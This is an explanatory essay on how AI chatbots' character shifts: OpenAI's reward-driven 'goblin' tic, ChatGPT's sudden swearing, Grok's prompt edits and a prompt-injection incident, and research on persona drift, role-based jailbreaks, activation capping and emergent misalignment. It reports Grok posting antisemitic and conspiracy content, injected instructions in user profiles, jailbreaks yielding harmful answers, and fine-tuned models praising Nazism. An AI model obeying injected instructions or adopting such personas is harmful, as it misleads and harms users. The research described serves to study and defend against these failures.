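One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy". It added a system prompt that described an enthusiastic, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published do not mention any creatures, but the replies did:

| Setting | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response (average = 1) |
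|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 |

The Nerdy setting's share of "goblin" mentions was almost 27 times its share of responses. The word was about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as in the other settings (26.7 divided by 0.34).

Some of this difference may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, where goblins are common. That could hardly explain a 78-fold difference, but OpenAI's next evidence is stronger because it compares replies to the same task.

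OpenAI used Codex to compare replies its models had written during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against those that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This percentage could come from as few as 21 datasets, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the percentage doesn't measure the strength of the preference, and a reward could favour goblins in most datasets by a very small margin.

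The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself or the style around it raised the score. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with a plain word and scored the reply again, but it reports no such test. Training may have much the same result either way, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a highly rated reply more likely, including words that didn't raise its score.

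### How the habit left its setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the model's input. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of replies mentioning a goblin tripled from 1% to 3% in the Nerdy setting. The share in the other settings would also roughly triple, perhaps from 0.01% to 0.03%. Goblins would still be 100 times as common in the Nerdy setting, even though their use had spread to all the others.

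This is not very surprising, because the model uses the same parameters with and without the Nerdy prompt. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after that prompt can therefore also affect responses without it. In the simplest case, training adds the same amount, b, to the score that the model gives "goblin" in every context. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so wherever the word is rare, its probability is multiplied by about e^b. If b is 1.1, the probability roughly triples, with or without the prompt. Real training is more complicated, and OpenAI does not describe what changed inside the model, but a shared increase like this would produce the pattern OpenAI found.

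The habit can spread further when developers reuse a model's replies as training material. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rated replies contain "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the model use the word more often in its rollouts, the replies it writes during training.
4. Some rollouts become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the replies it is given.
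5. The model becomes still more likely to write "goblin", so the next rollouts contain more goblins.

The fourth step can pass the habit to a model that was never trained with the reward. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the example reply, regardless of why that reply scored highly. If the example does not include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins without that prompt.

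OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, so the Nerdy prompt can't explain the increase. The reused examples may explain it. The reward may too, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI knew the reward was at fault. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train one copy of the model without the examples and another without the reward, and it reports no such experiment.

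The same kind of spread would matter more with a harmful trait. If a company offered an optional "supportive" personality and rewarded agreement when training it, the ordinary chatbot might start to agree with users more too, and a word search would not detect the change.

### Why goblins?

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes at least occasionally, so the model must have mentioned goblins before the reward could favour them. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, but does not explain why the model mentioned goblins rather than, say, wizards.

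Engineers have long joked about gremlins in their machines, so a playful reply about a software fault might well mention one, but this guess doesn't explain why the models also mentioned pigeons. OpenAI doubts that a broad internet trend was responsible, because it would have affected all the settings more evenly. This is a good argument about how the habit grew, but a trend could still have led to the first few mentions of goblins, which the reward then made more common. The choice of creatures may also have been luck. If a few early replies with high scores had mentioned otters, the same loop could have made otters common in ChatGPT's replies.

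The link between the reward and the first increase, the 175% rise in November, is also less certain than the rest. It is an inference, because OpenAI audited the reward after GPT-5.4 and reports no separate audit for GPT-5.1.

### Four remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, which was quick and required no retraining. If the people who had used it then saw "goblin" as rarely as everyone else, mentions would fall by about two-thirds. OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. But the model had not changed and could still produce the remaining third of mentions. People who liked the personality also lost it.

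Removing the reward stops future training from encouraging the words, but it does not change a model that has already learned them or the examples that such a model has written. OpenAI therefore also filtered out training data containing creature words, which breaks the loop at its fourth step. A crude filter would also remove a good answer about frog biology, and OpenAI does not explain how its filter distinguishes such answers from the tics. A word filter also leaves in any other mannerism the reward encouraged, unless someone has identified it.

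These two changes address the cause and should last longest. But OpenAI's account has no figures for a model trained entirely after them, so it does not show how well they worked.

They also came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animals or creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post about the instruction that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made the day before OpenAI explained it. Mollick assumed the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, since developers usually keep such prompts as short as possible.

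The ban did not remove the model's tendency to use creature words, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban for people who wanted the goblin references back. It was still a sensible stopgap for a verbal tic, because delaying or withdrawing GPT-5.5 would have denied users every other improvement in the model.

### Unprompted swearing in August 2026

In August 2026, ChatGPT users reported another change in vocabulary. The cause is unknown. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes a ChatGPT recipe that used an expletive when giving the quantity of green onions, and a conversation in which ChatGPT swore about an outage at GitHub, a site where programmers store code. ChatGPT had sworn occasionally before, but users now found its swearing much bolder.

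The change roughly coincided with a new default model for free users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that GPT-5.6 Luna would take over that week. OpenAI promised a more consistent tone in the post but did not mention swearing. The timing makes Luna an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI also updated the model for paying users the same day. The company declined to comment on the cause to Business Insider.

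OpenAI's Model Spec could have allowed ChatGPT to swear, but it does not explain why the swearing increased. The document treats the avoidance of swearing as a guideline that context can override, such as when a user asks ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate. Graham Barlow, an editor at TechRadar, thought this might be a clue, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that OpenAI had updated the document that week. But the version that OpenAI (2025) published in April 2025, sixteen months before the increase, already had both the guideline and the pirate example, and users had begun complaining before the week of the update.

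Barlow also suggested that ChatGPT was matching his tone. He had written "God damn" while criticising characters in a television series, but ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word. Alexis Boger, who uses the chatbot for work and recipes, joked to a friend that she had broken it because it was copying her swearing. It suggested "big ass kolaches" to her, and she thought the swearing later tapered off.

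Earlier research makes imitation plausible. Desmarais (2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Pragmatics* that gave ChatGPT 4.0 the messages from five escalating arguments and asked for the most plausible response to each. The model came to mirror the hostility, with insults and profanity. However, the study tested arguments rather than conversations about recipes, and GPT-5.6 is a much later model. One Reddit user, quoted in Russian in Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, rejected the explanation because they had never sworn at the chatbot. Imitation also doesn't explain why the change came in August, unless the new models imitate people more readily than the old ones did.

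The size of the change is unclear. The reports consist of screenshots and recollections, and people are more likely to notice and share swearing once others are talking about it. OpenAI could replay the same ordinary conversations with the old and new models and count the replies that contain swear words. If the new model swore more, the company could then check its training rewards for the cause, as it did for the goblins.

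It would be better to count replies that contain swearing than individual swear words. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) describes tests by the company Vals in which Inkling 2 Small, a model from another developer, wrote "fuck" 316 times across 2,655 runs. Only 50 runs contained the word, and two runaway runs accounted for 241 of the uses. The models tested swore in their working notes, typically when a task was going badly, and not in replies to users, so the finding does not explain the swearing in ChatGPT's recipes.

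## Grok's instruction changes in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the character of its chatbot Grok overnight in May 2025 and again in July, without retraining the model. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, spread over months, through several rounds of training. xAI traced the problems with Grok to the chatbot's instructions both times.

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network. Users tag it in a post, often to ask whether something is true, and it replies in public. Its input therefore contains strangers' posts as well as the system prompt.

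### Baseball and "white genocide"

On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk had often repeated this unfounded claim. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. When users objected, Grok apologised and then immediately returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

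xAI explained itself late on Thursday, in a statement that the Associated Press covered in Newsday (2025). An employee had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", and had got around the company's review process to do so. Users and journalists spotted the result the same day. xAI restored the earlier prompt on Wednesday, so the change was active for less than 21 hours.

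The company did not name the employee or publish the altered text. Grok told some users that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, but a chatbot can invent its instructions as easily as anything else. The consistency of Grok's answers was better evidence. Chatbots' answers normally vary, but Grok made nearly the same points every time, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written in a response and mistakenly made it appear far too often. This mistake is easy to make because a system prompt is part of the input for every question, including questions on unrelated subjects such as baseball.

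On 15 May Grok also wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the altered prompt. However, the prompt xAI published that Thursday included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which could have had the same effect.

xAI had already had a similar incident in February, when Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. After the second incident, xAI made three promises, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

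### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that the company edited the published prompt that weekend. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. By the morning of Tuesday 8 July, users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right, Fortune (2025) reported.

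That day, Grok linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism, named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

xAI blamed a different change from the one users had noticed. In its statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company wrote that an update to some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to the bot's input. It noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update. xAI did not identify who had made or approved the update. In May, someone had edited the prompt itself, but in July anyone who could change that code could also change what the model read, perhaps without realising it.

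To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to understand a post's tone and reflect it, and the third began "Reply to the post just like a human". xAI deleted the added instructions, reorganised the code, and tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong.

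The name "MechaHitler" remained on the web after xAI edited Grok's prompt. When users asked Grok 4, released on 9 July, for its surname, it searched the internet and found the meme. Bing's chatbot had found what people wrote about it in much the same way. Willison records that xAI fixed the problem by editing the prompt again, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### Why Grok copied the posts it read

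In an ordinary argument on X, a post that mocks someone's Jewish surname is quite likely to be followed by more mockery. If a user tags Grok under such a post, post-training normally makes the model reply instead as a polite assistant who objects or declines.

The three lines had the opposite effect. "Just like a human" steered the model towards imitating people on X instead of the assistant. The instruction to reflect the post's tone then made a sneer the expected reply to a sneering post, and the line about offending people removed a reason to avoid it. Bing's chatbot had also imitated its users, but xAI told Grok to imitate people.

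Once Grok had posted one such reply, the model could read it as part of the thread before replying again. Grok wrote "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme, about the surname, and repeated the phrase when it recommended Hitler. xAI said the instructions reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech.

The same lines would probably produce a friendly reply to a friendly post about gardening, so a developer who tested them only on ordinary posts might find nothing wrong.

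### Instructions or training?

The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt. He argued that a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been laxer about safety. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the official account. But on 12 July, the day xAI's statement appeared, he gave Bicking's view some support, writing that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes both the post and the statement.

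The timing suggests that the instructions were the cause, since the worst posts came within hours of the update. xAI also said that no other service running on its models was affected. *The New York Times* has shown that changing the prompt alone can greatly change Grok's answers. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the developer interface, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say when using the 16 May prompt but blamed the left when using the 6 July prompt.

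FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Changing the prompt evidently alters answers quickly but not very precisely. A version sold to businesses without xAI's instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the underlying model was not extremist by default. Survey questions don't put the model under the pressure of a hostile thread, so these results don't show how easily such a thread could push it towards extreme answers.

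Other tests suggest that Grok was easily prompted to produce hateful content. When a CNN correspondent asked Grok 4 to adopt a white nationalist tone, it produced an antisemitic rant, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. CNN repeated this several times over several days, until Grok stopped responding that way. Grok 4 came out after xAI had switched off the bot, so the outdated lines were probably not involved. Later, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six models recognised and countered hateful claims. Grok scored 21 out of 100 and Claude, the best, scored 80, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford*. A low score on this test does not necessarily mean that a model is inclined to write propaganda itself.

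The two explanations are compatible. The instructions probably set off the July posts, and weak training probably explains why three lines were enough. To separate the two, a researcher could give the same hostile threads to Grok 3 (the model behind the July posts) and several rivals, with and without the three lines, and count the antisemitic replies. If the rivals also gave antisemitic replies with the lines, the instructions would be a sufficient explanation. If only Grok did, the cause would be its training, and if Grok did so even without the lines, xAI overstated their importance. xAI must have some of these figures from its ablations but has not published them. Even the full experiment would not identify which part of training was responsible, because fine-tuning on narrow material can change a model's character broadly.

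Willison first suspected that the published line about "politically incorrect" claims had caused the outburst. TechYes reports that xAI removed the line on the evening of 8 July and restored it a week later. No comparable outburst followed its return, which suggests that the line alone was not enough to cause one, though the newer model may also have been more resistant.

### Were the promises kept?

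xAI did publish its prompts after May, but the record was incomplete when it mattered. Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the public collection, which is why he had suspected the wrong text. He called xAI's practice of updating the collection by hand inadequate and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

It is unclear whether xAI still publishes Grok's prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed the collection a year after xAI created it, but Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. Grok's website also accidentally exposed instructions for several optional characters, including one meant to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

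Publishing the prompts in full would still not reveal every change. In April 2025, Grok was still avoiding the criticism of Musk and Trump it had made earlier, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might be using other controls, such as fine-tuning.

xAI's promise to review prompt changes did not prevent the July incident. A reviewer who reads only edits to the prompt file will miss instructions that other code adds later. To catch these, xAI would have to compare the complete text that reaches the model before and after every update. Review also does little to stop edits that the owner wants. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

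xAI noticed the July posts in the morning but did not switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., more than three hours later. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a post in which the company credited X's users with helping it identify problems quickly. A monitoring team is of limited use unless someone on duty is allowed to switch off the bot immediately.

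Testing after every edit would probably have helped most. xAI wrote that it already ran evaluations and red-teaming before it released changes to the bot. Either the July update bypassed these tests, or the tests included no threads hostile enough to reveal the fault. Replaying a few hundred hostile threads after each change takes little compute compared with retraining a model. After the incident, xAI said that it had added new pre-release checks.

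Outsiders can also detect unannounced edits. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose. An auditor asks a chatbot the same general questions repeatedly on two dates, and a program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. The program averages the numbers for each date and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the dates many times, measuring the similarity after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as different as the original two, the program reports a change.

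In 50 comparisons using Grok 4's long public prompt and a version edited to favour conservative Christianity, the method made no mistakes. It could not be tried on the May prompt because xAI never released it. The method is so sensitive that correcting a typing error in a prompt can set it off. With a 5% threshold, a daily check on one topic would produce about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed. An auditor would still have to read the answers to find out whether the chatbot's views had changed.

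### Regulators and the incidents of 2026

Soon after the July posts, Poland announced it would report xAI to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. A planned partnership between xAI and the US government also failed to go ahead.

French prosecutors have gone furthest. In February 2026 police searched X's Paris office in an investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok and sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk and xAI under formal investigation. The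 European Commission is investigating another fault, described in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), in which users had Grok undress people in photographs, including children. These cases are mainly about harmful content and do not directly address who may edit a chatbot's instructions.

Grok misbehaved again in August 2026, when it falsely accused Musk of a crime and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) gives the chatbot's own explanation, that outsiders had slipped instructions into its input. This is more believable than most of what chatbots write about themselves, because IBTimes UK had already reported that users were exploiting the short biographies on their X profiles. (A run of nonsensical replies later that month was a technical fault,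 according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026).)

In this case, users rather than xAI had apparently supplied the instructions, so reviewing employees' edits would not have stopped them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had warned xAI about this weakness. In December 2024 he showed that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which let an attacker target particular people with hidden instructions. xAI closed all his reports as "Informational".

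## Experiments on drift away from the assistant persona

Microsoft and xAI offered plausible explanations for their chatbots' changes of character, but neither published an experiment that separated the possible causes. Researchers can run such experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can measure a model's internal activity during a conversation, alter that activity, and see whether its character changes.

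### Finding a persona inside a model

While a model reads or writes, each layer turns every piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To find out how the model represents a character, researchers record the activations while it plays that character and while it does not. They average each set and subtract one average from the other. The resulting list of numbers is a vector, which marks a direction in the space of possible activations.

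In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues used this method on Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used another model to select the answers that were in character, then averaged the activations from those answers to get the role's vector. They also collected answers from each model without an assigned role, using neutral instructions or none.

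The Assistant Axis is the ordinary assistant's average activations minus the average of the role vectors. If activations had only two numbers, and the assistant averaged (3, 4) and the roles averaged (0, 0), the axis would be (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling it to a length of 1. The researchers measure how assistant-like a reply is by multiplying its activations by the scaled axis, number by number, and adding the results. The ordinary assistant would score 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and the average role would score 0.

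Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction in which the role vectors differed most from each other, without using the ordinary assistant's answers. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The ordinary assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, and the direction was quite similar to the axis. This suggests that the axis reflects more than the difference that would appear between any two sets of answers.

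### Steering along the axis

A pattern of activity can accompany a persona without causing it. To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations while the models generated text.

When Qwen was given the role of a debugger in its system prompt and a user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When it was steered away from the assistant persona, it said it was "Alex Carter", a software developer with more than ten years' experience. When steered further, it wrote that it prayed "to the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also took on other identities, though Gemma's were more often nonhuman.

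The researchers then tried 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that assigned the model a role, such as an eco-extremist. Depending on the model, these produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when the same questions came without a role. Steering the models towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers considerably. The models mostly still answered, but suggested a boycott, for example, instead of sabotage.

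The prompts stayed the same, so the steering must have caused these differences. This is good evidence that the axis affects which character a model plays, although steering may also change other things.

Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. The researchers applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama that had not been post-trained, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end led the models to describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. This fits Marks and colleagues' persona selection model.

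### Four kinds of conversation

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user to make sure the results did not depend on one simulated user's habits. The models under test had no system prompt.

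In coding and writing conversations, all three models drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Personal confessions drew them away, as did complaints that the model was "still hedging" and requests to write in a particular author's voice.

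This suggests that the models respond largely to what the user has just written, rather than drifting steadily with every turn. The turn limits that Microsoft imposed on Bing's chatbot may therefore have worked partly by leaving users less time to reach such subjects. Lu and colleagues also found that ordinary questions could bring a model back to the assistant persona. They gave Qwen a jailbreak that made it act as an information broker for insider traders, then asked it for several practical explanations. Its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

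Distance from the assistant end only moderately predicts harmful answers. The researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

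### Activation capping

Constant steering can make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a set level on the axis. At each chosen layer, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed, so the method sets a minimum despite its name.

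In the two-number example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 5. A reply with activations of (2, 1) has a position of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is 3 below the minimum. The rule therefore adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (3.8, 3.4), whose position is 5. The part of the activations at right angles to the axis stays the same. A reply with a position of 6 would not change.

Anthropic, which helped run the research, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged. However, the minimum that worked best was close to the ordinary assistant's average position. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around that average, capping would also correct about half of their activations, though usually by a small amount.

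The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, according to *The Assistant Axis* (Anthropic's own summary gives roughly 50%). The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a 60% reduction, a jailbreak that worked 65% of the time would still work about 26% of the time. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

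These figures are for jailbreaks. The evidence on drift itself is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening an AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version treated the message as a sign of serious distress. The replays kept the user's messages the same, but a real user would have reacted to the different replies, so the conversations might have gone differently.

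### Long coding sessions

*ContextEcho*, the benchmark that Ding and colleagues introduced in May 2026, found drift in the kind of work that had seemed safe. Its main session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contains 1,242 user turns and 9,643 model actions, such as running a command. The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations at 12 points in this session, and later added 56 others for a smaller set of models.

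Claude Haiku 4.5 scored an average of 0.83 points lower on the 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner than it did with meaningless filler, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models would drift. In September tests of newer models, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 0.16 and GPT-6 lost almost nothing. The models showed practically no drift on simple factual questions, such as the capital of France.

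The size of the drift depends heavily on which model does the scoring. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.17 points to a gain of 0.12 across five scoring models, so the scores were inconsistent on whether it had drifted at all. The rankings were more consistent, with all five showing more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The 23 models also all read a session that Claude had written, so some may have been copying Claude's manner instead of losing their own. Ding and colleagues have not tested every model on sessions it wrote itself.

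These results seem to conflict with *The Assistant Axis*, in which coding kept models in character. The longer sessions can't fully explain the difference, because Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after one step and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th. The timing of the measurement probably matters more. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues told it to set the coding aside and then asked about its tastes or feelings. A model could stay in character while coding but answer differently when asked about itself.

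Drift also depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B appear in both studies. Llama held steady in *ContextEcho* as well, while Qwen drifted in all 57 sessions, by 0.47 points on average.

Ding and colleagues also used Qwen to test whether position on the axis and tone of voice measure the same thing. After a coding session moved Qwen's activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the researchers steered them back, but the tone score of its replies fell by 0.24 points instead of recovering. The two measurements are therefore partly separate, and "drift" in one study need not mean drift in the other. The test is not decisive, because the researchers steered only one layer, and capping worked only across several.

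A shift in tone can be harmless, and a developer may even want its chatbot to have a favourite programming language. The session also affected how well models followed simple instructions. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Claude models tended to write much longer replies after a real session than after filler. But Opus 4.1, whose tone had not drifted, typically wrote seven to ten times as much, so drift alone does not explain the extra length. A small test on new programming tasks found no consistent loss of ability.

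### Compaction and reminders

When a coding session becomes too long for the model's input, the program replaces earlier messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Across 169 compactions, the average drift from the original persona changed by only 0.03 points, well within the margin that the researchers had decided to treat as no change. A likely reason is that the summary still describes real work. Sessions with their contents shuffled, and even sessions on unrelated work, shifted the tone about as much as the original session did.

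A short reminder worked much better. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens (pieces of text), which told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer with a bare command. They compared it with unrelated exchanges of the same shape, using Claude Sonnet 5 and ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
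| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder of identity, with a sample command | 2.91 |
| The same instructions before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The reminder still worked about 100 messages later. Part of its effect doesn't depend on its content, since an exchange about unit conversions also raised the score by almost half a point. The rest is less impressive than it looks, because the reminder practically supplies the answer. A model that has just read that it has no preferences will naturally deny having a favourite language, which raises its score. On four strict formatting tasks, where the reminder gave no such help, it raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, and the unit conversions raised it to 89%.

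Developers also have to decide when to repeat a reminder. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, compared several methods in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about school. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had largely stopped seeming to have ADHD. The table shows how much each method slowed the decline:

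| Reminder | On a fixed schedule | When the score had drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22% | 27% |
| The full description of the persona again | 35% | 38% |
| A new instruction about particular behaviours | Not tested | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no reliable advantage. The reminder came only after the persona had already changed, and the scores crossed the threshold so often that waiting did not reduce the number of reminders. The tailored instructions did best by far, but the model that wrote them could see which of the 18 symptoms had changed, and the judges then rated the same 18. As in *ContextEcho*, the remedy was partly fitted to the test used to evaluate it.

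The program removed each reminder after one reply, and the student's symptoms tended to fade before the next reminder. Ding and colleagues left their reminder in the conversation, which may be why its effect lasted. Another difference is that the student is a role the ordinary assistant plays, so a reminder that keeps a model in that role may not help keep it from taking on other roles.

### Changes made by training

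Training, unlike drift, changes a model's parameters, and it can affect much more than the behaviour it targets. For example, a reward for a playful style spread mentions of goblins through OpenAI's models. Researchers have also found a far more serious case of this.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also answered some unrelated questions by praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure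 was about 50%.

Models trained on the same insecure code did not change in this way if the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. This would make sense if pretraining leaves a model with many characters. Someone who slips security flaws into a trusting user's program is probably malicious, so training the model to write like that person also makes it more likely to write like them elsewhere.

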